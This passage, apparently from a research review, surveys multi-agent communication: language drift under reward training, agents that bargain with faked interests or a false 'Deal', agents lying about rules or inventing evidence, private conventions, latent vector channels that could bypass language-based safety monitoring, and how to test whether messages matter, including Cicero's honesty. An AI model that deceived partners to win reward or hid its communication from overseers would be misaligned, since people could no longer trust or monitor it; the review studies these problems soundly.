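*STRONGER TOGETHER*, another ICLR 2026 paper, points out a technical difficulty specific to joint training. GRPO scores an answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt, but in a team, prompts differ by role and by turn. If Bob reads a good solution from Alice in one attempt and a poor one in another, he is more likely to succeed in the first even if he reasons no better, so comparing the two attempts partly measures Alice's work. SDRL avoids this by sampling several replies to the same pair of solutions.

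*MARSHAL* (2025) takes a less direct approach, training language models by self-play in strategic games to improve their reasoning in multi-agent systems. Games supply as many opponents and results as the training needs, without a collection of solved maths problems. They may teach a model to follow what others know and want, but a player can also win because its opponent made a mistake, whereas the correctness of a maths solution doesn't depend on what other agents do. Tests would therefore have to show that models trained this way can reject a persuasive wrong solution as well as accept a good one.

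## Does training by reward keep the language readable and truthful?

A reward for winning a game, getting a good price or solving a maths problem depends on the result, and only indirectly on the words that led to it. Training on such a reward can make messages unreadable, or leave them readable but change what the words mean. Even if the words keep their ordinary meaning, a message can be insincere, in that it doesn't match what the speaker knows or is about to do.

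In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain with a partner by chat over how to divide books, hats and balls. Their most aggressive agent sometimes began a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. These messages are readable English, but "deal" no longer means that the agent accepts.

In another conversation, only the two hats had any value to the agent. It first offered the ball in return for everything else, including four books. When the human partner refused, the agent conceded the books, kept the hats and got the maximum of 10 points. It used words with their usual meanings but faked its interest in the books.

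### Better bargains against the wrong partner

In this game, each player knows only their own values for the items, which add up to 10 points. Both players get nothing if they fail to agree. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between people and trained a small network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they trained it further by having it negotiate against a copy of itself, with the points as the reward.

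When both copies learned, their language moved away from human English. The researchers therefore froze one copy and added an imitation update after every four RL updates. They don't report how bad the English became without these safeguards. With them, the model's perplexity on human messages (a measure of how poorly it predicts them) rose only from 5.5 to 5.9. That rise may reflect a different strategy as much as worse English.

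They also had the agent plan before each turn by drafting ten messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the best expected score. The table gives average points for the agent and its partner, counting failed deals as zero.

| Agent | With the frozen imitation model | With people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
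| RL | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL and planning | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

RL greatly improved the agents' results against the frozen imitation model but not against people. The trained agents often repeated the same demand in different words. The imitation model tended to give in, but people often preferred to leave with nothing. An imitation agent and a person together earned 10.5 points, compared with 8.8 for the most aggressive agent and a person.

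The false "Deal", which frustrated human partners, probably has a similar origin. In the human conversations, a message that begins with agreement usually comes at the end, and the partner rarely keeps negotiating. A model trained on these conversations therefore predicts that an offer is more likely to succeed if it starts with "Deal".

### What people still understand

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested how well people understand speaker models trained by reward. They distinguish structural learning, in which a model learns from text what normal English looks like, from functional learning, in which it learns from reward what to say to get a result.

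In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener has to pick the right scene. Both get a reward of +1 if the listener succeeds and −1 otherwise. Most of the speakers first learned to write captions for single scenes. They then trained with a listener that was learning too, after which people took over the listener's part and gave 400 answers per speaker. These are the success rates for pairs of similar scenes:

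| How the speaker learned | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward at the same time | 94% | 71% |
| Captions, then frozen; reward trains only the choice of caption | 83% | 86% |

With two scenes to choose from, 50% is chance, so people understood nothing of the code that came from reward alone. More worryingly, reward also made a speaker with good English less useful to people, even though its training partner picked the right scene more often. For a scene with a tent, the speaker without a KL penalty kept repeating the word "camping". With the penalty, it wrote that Mike was sitting "on the tent", which is grammatical but wrong.

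Lazaridou and colleagues call the loss of grammar "structural drift" and the loss of literal meaning "semantic drift". They also describe "pragmatic drift", in which a sentence is correct and true, but the training partner reads more into it than a person would. To isolate pragmatic drift, they let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written. As they allowed more parts of the two agents to learn together, success with the training partner rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%.

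In one game, the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, but the trained listener still picked the right one. The two agents had evidently developed a private convention, which checking their messages for grammar and truth would not have revealed.

### Staying close to the original model

A KL penalty towards the original model affects messages in the same way that piKL's penalty affects moves. If one message earns $\Delta r$ more reward than another, training multiplies the original odds of the first against the second by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes an honest message with probability 0.8 and a lie with probability 0.2, and the lie earns one point more. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of lying rise from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^2 \approx 1.85$, a probability of 0.65. If a string of nonsense also earned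 the extra point, but the original model wrote it only once in a billion messages, its probability would rise to only about three in a billion. The penalty therefore protects against gibberish much better than against lies that people often tell.

The penalty also keeps the model close to the original where a change would help. In the cartoon game, it lowered performance with the training partner by three percentage points. The penalty made the speaker easier for people to understand, but people still did better with the speaker that had no reward training.

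A less resource-intensive variant adds a reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that this reward reduced drift somewhat in a translation game but did not preserve meaning, and that the agents overused common grammatical words. Preserving meaning requires a constraint that ties words to their content, such as LangGround's alignment loss.

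### Going back to human examples

Lewis and colleagues' method alternates imitation with self-play, which leaves open which should come first. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that using all the human examples for imitation before any self-play works best.

A small test with ten objects and ten words suggests why. Agents that started with self-play invented a code that worked. When they then learned the correct words for some objects, this overwrote parts of the code, and different words came to stand for the same object. Agents that started with the correct words used self-play to find words for the remaining objects, since each needed its own.

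In a harder game that used English descriptions of photographs, the agents had to keep returning to the human examples after self-play began. Their English usually got worse after a round of self-play and recovered in the next round of imitation, and it improved over many rounds. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, but most schedules for alternating the two gave similar results.

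This method needs human examples of the task itself and uses some of the training to repair damage from the previous round. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, generate the examples instead. They copy the agent, train the copy on reward, train the original to imitate the copy's messages, and repeat. They report less drift and better results on the task.

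### Freezing the speaker

The speaker in the last row of the cartoon table uses a propose-then-choose design, like the first Werewolf agent. A frozen captioning model writes 20 descriptions, and a small network trained by reward picks one. People understood this speaker better than the one without reward training, because it learned to pick captions that distinguish the two scenes.

As in Werewolf, though, the speaker can only say what the frozen model proposes. Lazaridou and colleagues expected poor results from more general models, whose proposals might not fit the situation. This is probably less of a problem for current models, which can read a description of the situation before they write. Training the speaker to choose among proposals can also shift the meaning of words. One version of the speaker described the tent as "in the tree" when it was on the ground.

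### Several tasks, one vocabulary

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) train one agent to carry out instructions in several tasks, each with its own instructor. A small game shows how this can stabilise the meaning of words. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue". An executor then pushes a button. Pushing red after a triangle or blue after a square earns a reward.

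Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor says the right words and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor does what the words say. In the paper's analysis, training changes them at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Their sum therefore changes at the rate $\theta_I + \theta_E - 1$. If it starts below 1, it keeps falling until both are zero. For example, if the executor initially obeys 60% of the time and the instructor is right 30% of the time, the executor ends up always pushing blue when it hears "push red", and the pair gets the full reward with the meanings reversed.

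We can add a second task with the opposite rule, blue for a triangle and red for a square, and an instructor that starts with the same habits. Actions that were mistakes in the first task are correct in the second, so training on the two tasks changes the executor in opposite directions. If $\theta_{I1}$ and $\theta_{I2}$ are the probabilities that the two instructors say "push red" after a triangle, the executor changes at the rate $\theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}$, which is zero at first. Meanwhile, both instructors adapt to an executor that mostly obeys. $\theta_{I1}$ rises and $\theta_{I2}$ falls, so the executor learns to obey completely. The proof covers only agents as simple as these.

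The researchers then tried the method in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders such as "attack with dragon". The instructor picks from 500 sentences that people had written, so only the meaning can drift. Agents trained on the original rules sometimes built spearmen when ordered to build swordmen, because spearmen are slightly stronger. Training on three versions of the game with different unit strengths reduced such substitutions. The probability of building the wrong unit, summed over the unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98.

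The executor trained on three versions had played three times as many games in total, though. Against an executor with an equal total, all on the original rules, the comparison looks like this:

| Test | Trained on one version | Trained on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules, familiar instructor | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Original rules, instructor that imitates people | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Three new sets of rules, unfamiliar instructors | 68.7% to 85.9% | 72.9% to 88.3% |

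Multitask training lowered performance with the familiar partner by about ten points and raised it with new partners by between one and four, for the same amount of play. That may be worthwhile for an agent that has to work with people. A designer also needs several tasks that use the same words in usefully different ways.

### The case against human language

Preserving English would be pointless if machines had a better way to communicate. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that English is a poor medium for coordination between machines. A language model works internally with long lists of numbers, and many different internal states lead to the same sentence, so a receiver can't recover the sender's state from the sentence. The errors accumulate over a long exchange. They would rather build new models that keep track of roles and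 shared tasks, and have agents exchange structured vectors.

Putting a state into language does lose information, but a receiver rarely needs the sender's whole state. "The prey is at (1, 3)" leaves out nearly everything in a predator's network, but its teammates can still use it to decide where to go. Zhou and colleagues also point to language-model agents that report a task as finished without doing it. Such failures don't show that agents exchanging vectors would do better.

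More direct evidence comes from systems in which language models pass each other internal data. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists methods that send averaged word embeddings, hidden states or key-value caches. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for every token a model has read, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

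*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to convert one model's cache and merge it with another's. With a receiving model of 0.6 billion parameters and three different senders, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than with text messages. In one setting, the time per question fell from 1.6 seconds to 0.45, mainly because the sender no longer had to write an 80-token explanation.

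Much of the gain in accuracy did not come from a second model's knowledge. The receiver averaged 41.5% when fine-tuned alone, 46.4% when it merged caches with a copy of itself and 48.0% when it merged them with a different model's. The researchers also trained the merging network on 500,000 examples, whereas the models that exchanged text had no training in working together.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, pass caches between agents without extra training. Instead of writing words, each agent feeds its last internal vector back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps. It then hands its cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes an answer. Compared with the same teams using text, accuracy was 2.8% higher for agents working in a chain and 4.6% higher for specialists reporting to a summariser. The paper highlights a larger gain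 of 14.6%, but that is over a single model. The savings are more impressive, with the teams running about four times as fast and producing 71% to 84% fewer output tokens.

Even when sending a message works better than sending none, the gain may have little to do with what the message contains. Zhang and Emu (2026) swapped caches between questions in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. On one set of maths problems, the correct cache raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, and a cache from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points.

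### What words are still good for

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that when agents exchange vectors, nobody else can follow the conversation. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), which proposes such a system, acknowledges that agents could use it to bypass language-based safety mechanisms. Zou and colleagues offer a debugging mode that turns the vectors into text, but as with LangGround's translations, the text isn't what the agents exchange. Zhou and colleagues themselves consider natural language irreplaceable when people need to monitor or debug a system.

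Agents that communicate in words can also work with new partners. The method of Fu and colleagues needs a trained converter for each pair of models, and they leave open how to extend it to large groups. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no converter, but its method works only for models whose caches have the same dimensions, and its tests use only Qwen3 models. *Beyond tokens* adds that data passed between agents needs version numbers, access control and compatibility checks. Vectors therefore make most sense when one developer controls all the models in a team and speed matters more than a readable record.

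### Rewarding the truth

A readable record may still contain many lies. The KL penalty and imitation keep a model close to the way people write, and people sometimes lie. A frozen speaker can propose a lie that the trained policy picks. Multitask training helps the word "swordman" keep its meaning, which also makes a false report about swordmen more believable.

Recent experiments confirm that agents can write good English and still be dishonest. The haggling agents trained by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen became less honest despite a KL penalty. One of Piche and colleagues' agents learned to lie about the rules of rock, paper, scissors, and Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates invented evidence for correct accusations. The theory of cheap talk would roughly predict this, since each reward depended on how the listener reacted.

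To change this, the designer has to make the reward or the data favour truthful messages. In the game with books and hats, the program stores each item's value to each player, so it could deduct points for a false claim. If a lie gains $g$ points and the program detects it with probability $q$, the penalty $c$ removes the incentive only when $qc > g$. If a lie gains 2 points and the program detects half of all lies, the penalty has to be more than 4 points. Training would still favour lies that the program never detects.

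The agent that pretended to want the books would pass such a test, because it made an offer and never said what the books were worth. If the program also compared offers with values, it would punish ordinary haggling too, in which people routinely ask for more than they expect to get.

Cicero's designers aimed for truthful messages through the training data instead, by pairing each message with orders that would have made it true. But the model learned nothing from those pairs about keeping a promise after its plan changed, and much of the dispute over Cicero's honesty is about such promises.

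## How can one tell whether the messages do any work?

A message can be readable and true and still make no difference, because the listener would have done the same without it. A high score with communication switched on doesn't rule this out. Agents may score well through good tactics or habits they share from training together. Language models may also benefit from the extra computation of writing and reading messages, whatever the messages say. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of invented codes, describes experiments in which large enough networks memorised their environment and solved the task without using the language.

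### Signals that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two things to measure, both of which communication requires. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change what another agent does.

One might expect signalling to appear only where somebody listens, since informative messages otherwise gain the speaker nothing. Lowe and colleagues found that this is wrong. They trained pairs of agents on small games with two, four or eight actions. Both agents see both sets of payoffs, which change at random every round. They exchange symbols and then act at the same moment. To measure signalling, the researchers calculated how much an agent's message $m$ reveals about its own next action $a$:

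$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

This quantity, called speaker consistency, is zero when the message reveals nothing. In the two-action game it was 0.20, and one agent seemed to be announcing its plans. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. An agent's messages could no longer affect its partner, yet speaker consistency was still 0.20. In the eight-action game, it was 0.54 with normal delivery and 0.60 with random replacements.

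The symbols lined up with the actions by accident, because the same layers of the network fed both the action and the message. To choose good actions, those layers had to sort situations by the action each called for. Speaker consistency was 0.17 even when the researchers didn't train the message output at all, and it fell to 0.03 when messages and actions came from separate networks.

The listeners, meanwhile, mostly ignored the symbols. In 89% of test games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight, changing the message had practically no effect on the listener's choice. The listener could already learn from the payoffs nearly everything that the message could convey. Checking whether the messages in a transcript make sense therefore tests only the speaker.

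### Changing the message and nothing else

To test listening, an experimenter has to interfere with the messages. There are four common ways to do it:

- Remove the messages and play the same games again. The drop in score looks like the value of communication, but neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input. A team that has never experienced silence may play badly for that reason alone.
- Shuffle the messages between games. Each listener still receives a message of the usual kind, but it describes a different situation.
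- Stop a game at one decision, replace a single message and compare the listener's action probabilities before and after.
- Pair agents from separate training runs. If the score collapses, the agents probably relied on a private convention. LangGround's games with GPT-4 were a test of this type.

Suppose a team wins 60% of its games normally, 58% with shuffled messages and 45% with silence. The total effect of 15 points splits into two parts:

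$$60 - 45 = (60 - 58) + (58 - 45) = 2 + 13.$$

The content of the messages adds only 2 points. The other 13 come from having messages at all or from the agents being unused to silence. To find out which, the experimenter can train another team without messages from the start, as Lowe and colleagues recommend. If that team wins 57%, most of the 13 points came from the unfamiliar silence. If it wins only 45%, having messages helps even when they are about the wrong game, perhaps because they let a language model do more computation.

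Two points is also too small a difference to detect without thousands of games in each condition. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) shows how large chance differences can be. It compared several ways for language-model agents to share warnings about failed attempts at customer-service tasks. On the first attempt there were no warnings to share, so the systems should have performed equally. In one batch of 100 tasks, two of them differed by 18 percentage points, and in the next batch by 3 points in the other direction. Seven of ten recent coordination systems reported gains below the range observed in this study. Those experiments need repeating, though the gains may be real, since the noise may be smaller with other models and tasks.

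In the invented example, shuffled messages did less harm than silence, but they can also do more. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and let them exchange vectors. The agent that had to answer was right 72.6% of the time without messages, 80.8% with the correct messages and 46.8% with messages from another question. This is excellent evidence that the agent listens to the messages. But only 8.2 of the 34 points between correct and wrong messages are an improvement over silence, and the other 25.8 are harm from the wrong messages.

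Replacing the message with neutral text avoids some of this problem. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) replays an agent's decision with the original message, with no message, and with neutral text of the same word count. It also delivers the original message after the agent has committed to its action, too late to affect that choice.

Another control tests whether a second agent is needed. Zhang and Emu had the receiving model write a message to itself, using about as much computation as the sender. On a set of school maths problems, a small model scored 5.2 points higher with the sender's message about the right problem than with one about another problem, so the content was useful. But the model scored no higher with the sender's message than with its own, so it could have supplied that content alone.

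### How far one message moves a listener

Replacing a single message gives a more direct measure of listening. Lowe and colleagues call it the causal influence of communication. In one fixed situation, it can be written as

$$I = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)},$$

where $a$ is now the *listener's* action and $p(a)$ is its average probability over the possible messages. Suppose a villager in Werewolf can vote against X or Y, and a speaker is equally likely to accuse either. If the villager votes against the accused with probability 0.7, the influence is 0.12 bits. At 0.9 it is 0.53 bits, and a villager who always obeys gives the maximum of 1 bit. If the accusation doesn't change the vote, the influence is zero.

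The experimenter has to measure the connection between the message and the listener's action separately for each situation, then average the results. Suppose "I will go left" means that the listener should go left in half the games and right in the other half. Pooling the games would show no connection, even if the listener used the message perfectly every time.

Influence isn't the same as usefulness. Zhang and Emu found that messages could strongly change a model's predictions without making its answers more accurate.

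The method also works with ordinary text. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four small language models played simple games for ten rounds. They switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. The researchers replayed decisions with the partner's real message, with unrelated text, with the same words attributed to the other player, and with no message. In Qwen, one of the four models, the current message made each choice less random and kept its action probabilities steadier from round to round.

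### Did Cicero win by talking?

Cicero's high rank in the online league did not show how much its messages had contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) investigated this using games between copies of Cicero and games against people.

In each of 180 games between seven copies, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and four were silent. These three had full language in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about moves got through. In the remaining 60, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old human games, matched by sender, recipient and year. This is much like shuffling, because it keeps the form of a conversation but makes the content wrong.

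The content of the messages hardly mattered. The best condition, in which messages were only about moves, gave a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gave a player 2.8 more centres. Talk may still help a little, and copies of one program may need to talk less than people do because they already predict each other well.

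The team then ran 24 games with two to four people each, and Cicero played the remaining powers. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. Unlike in Meta's league, the human players knew that programs were taking part. They entered their planned moves before each negotiation and marked the messages they sent as true, false or neutral, and those they received as true or false. The researchers took Cicero's plans from its logged intents.

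A trained parser turns messages into a formal description of the actions they mention, so that the messages can be compared with the players' moves. If a player commits to a move and then doesn't make it, the program counts a broken commitment. It counts persuasion when a player suggests a move that wasn't in the recipient's original plan and the recipient then makes it. For example, if Germany plans to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England suggests it, the program counts this as persuasion by England.

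| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, and equally good players in those seats would have won about 14. Persuasion clearly wasn't the source of this advantage, because people were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Some of that difference in persuasion may come from distrust, though. Players became good at recognising the program, and they suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people.

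Their suspicion was mostly misplaced. The broken commitments in the table roughly supply the count that was missing from the dispute over Cicero's honesty, and they suggest that Cicero broke its word less often than people did. However, only about half of the cases the program flagged were genuine, and it missed about three in ten genuine cases. It also counts broken commitments per message rather than per promise, which favours a player who writes a lot, as Cicero does. And it can't detect false agreement to a general alliance, as when a human playing Italy welcomed an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then deceived it.

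People deliberately lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3%) and 45 of their messages to other people (about 2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues give lower rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. This doesn't account for people writing more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other.

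Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins by strategy and hasn't mastered communication, and the evidence supports this fairly well. The most direct test would be to have people play against Cicero with its messages blocked or shuffled, but in every game with people, Cicero had full use of language.

### Does better training make a better discussion partner?

Tests of communication can also compare training methods. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to join a group discussion and prompt the others to reconsider their reasoning, without giving them the answer.

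One task is a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and the group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is to turn over A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break it.

The researchers compared six ways of training the adviser, mostly with examples that GPT-4o had written and scored. PPO was the only standard RL method. FAAF, which the same researchers had developed earlier, learns from pairs of better and worse interventions, and its training also uses a description of what the group disagrees about. Copies of GPT-4o-mini played the other group members in 50 discussions of ten turns each. In a second test, the researchers told these partners to acknowledge the advice but not to follow it. Agreement in the table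 is the fraction of all possible statements about the task that the group held in common.

| Training | Correct, ordinary partners | Agreement, ordinary partners | Correct, partners told not to follow advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good interventions | 35.5% | 20.4% | 28.3% |
| Imitation of recorded discussions | 36.9% | 21.0% | 47.4% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 20.9% | 42.8% |
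| IPO, a variant of DPO | 35.2% | 20.5% | 39.1% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 20.1% | 52.6% |

FAAF produced the most correct solutions but not the most agreement. In another task, where groups work out the weights of blocks, the DPO adviser's groups agreed on more statements than FAAF's (5.7 against 5.1), but a larger share of those statements were wrong (16.6% against 7.1%). Judging advisers only by agreement would therefore favour one whose groups are less accurate.

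Nath and colleagues attribute the differences to how partners change a message's effect. Standard training assumes that the action an agent chooses is the one that occurs, but a partner may reinterpret or ignore advice. This concern is sensible, but the results don't fit it well, since four of the six advisers did better when partners were told not to follow them. The researchers suggest that partners who kept restating the advice gradually settled on consistent beliefs. Alternatively, any interruption may make the group think again. The main comparison can't separate these explanations because it has no group without an adviser and no group that receives advice from another discussion.

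The reported standard errors of about one percentage point also look too small. Fifty independent results near 50% would have a standard error of about seven points, so the calculation probably treats many answers from the same discussion as independent. FAAF's lead is promising, but it needs to be tested on more discussions and with people instead of GPT-4o-mini.

### What coordination benchmarks leave out

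Some benchmarks of coordination contain almost no communication. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses four cooperative games in which the agents choose moves but don't write to each other, apart from fixed hints in the card game Hanabi. It also has 198 multiple-choice questions that separately test understanding the environment, inferring a partner's intentions, and planning together. The models of the time were best at understanding the environment, and some did worse than random guessing at joint planning. These questions can help explain why a team fails, but they don't show whether a model can write or use a message.

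*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Alem that separate coordination from general skill. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% for coordinated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%, and its coordination score almost equalled that of RL agents trained for a billion steps. Mixed teams of different models coordinated less well than teams of one model. Removing communication hurt coordination more than removing memory or reasoning did. As in the invented example, though, a drop in performance without communication doesn't show how much the content of the messages contributed.

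*AgentWorld* (2026) has more informative controls. In one, the agents can't communicate but receive a shared plan that people wrote in advance, which helps separate the value of having a plan from the value of talking during the task. In another, one agent reads every message and coordinates the whole team. This raised the success rate from 52% to 60%, so much of the remaining difficulty probably lies in planning rather than communication.

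Counting messages cannot replace such controls. In *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (2026), a filter that judges whether each message is worth sending cut the average number of messages from 51 to 14, and the success rate rose. Shuffling would be easy to add to most of these benchmarks because the logs already contain the messages from other games.
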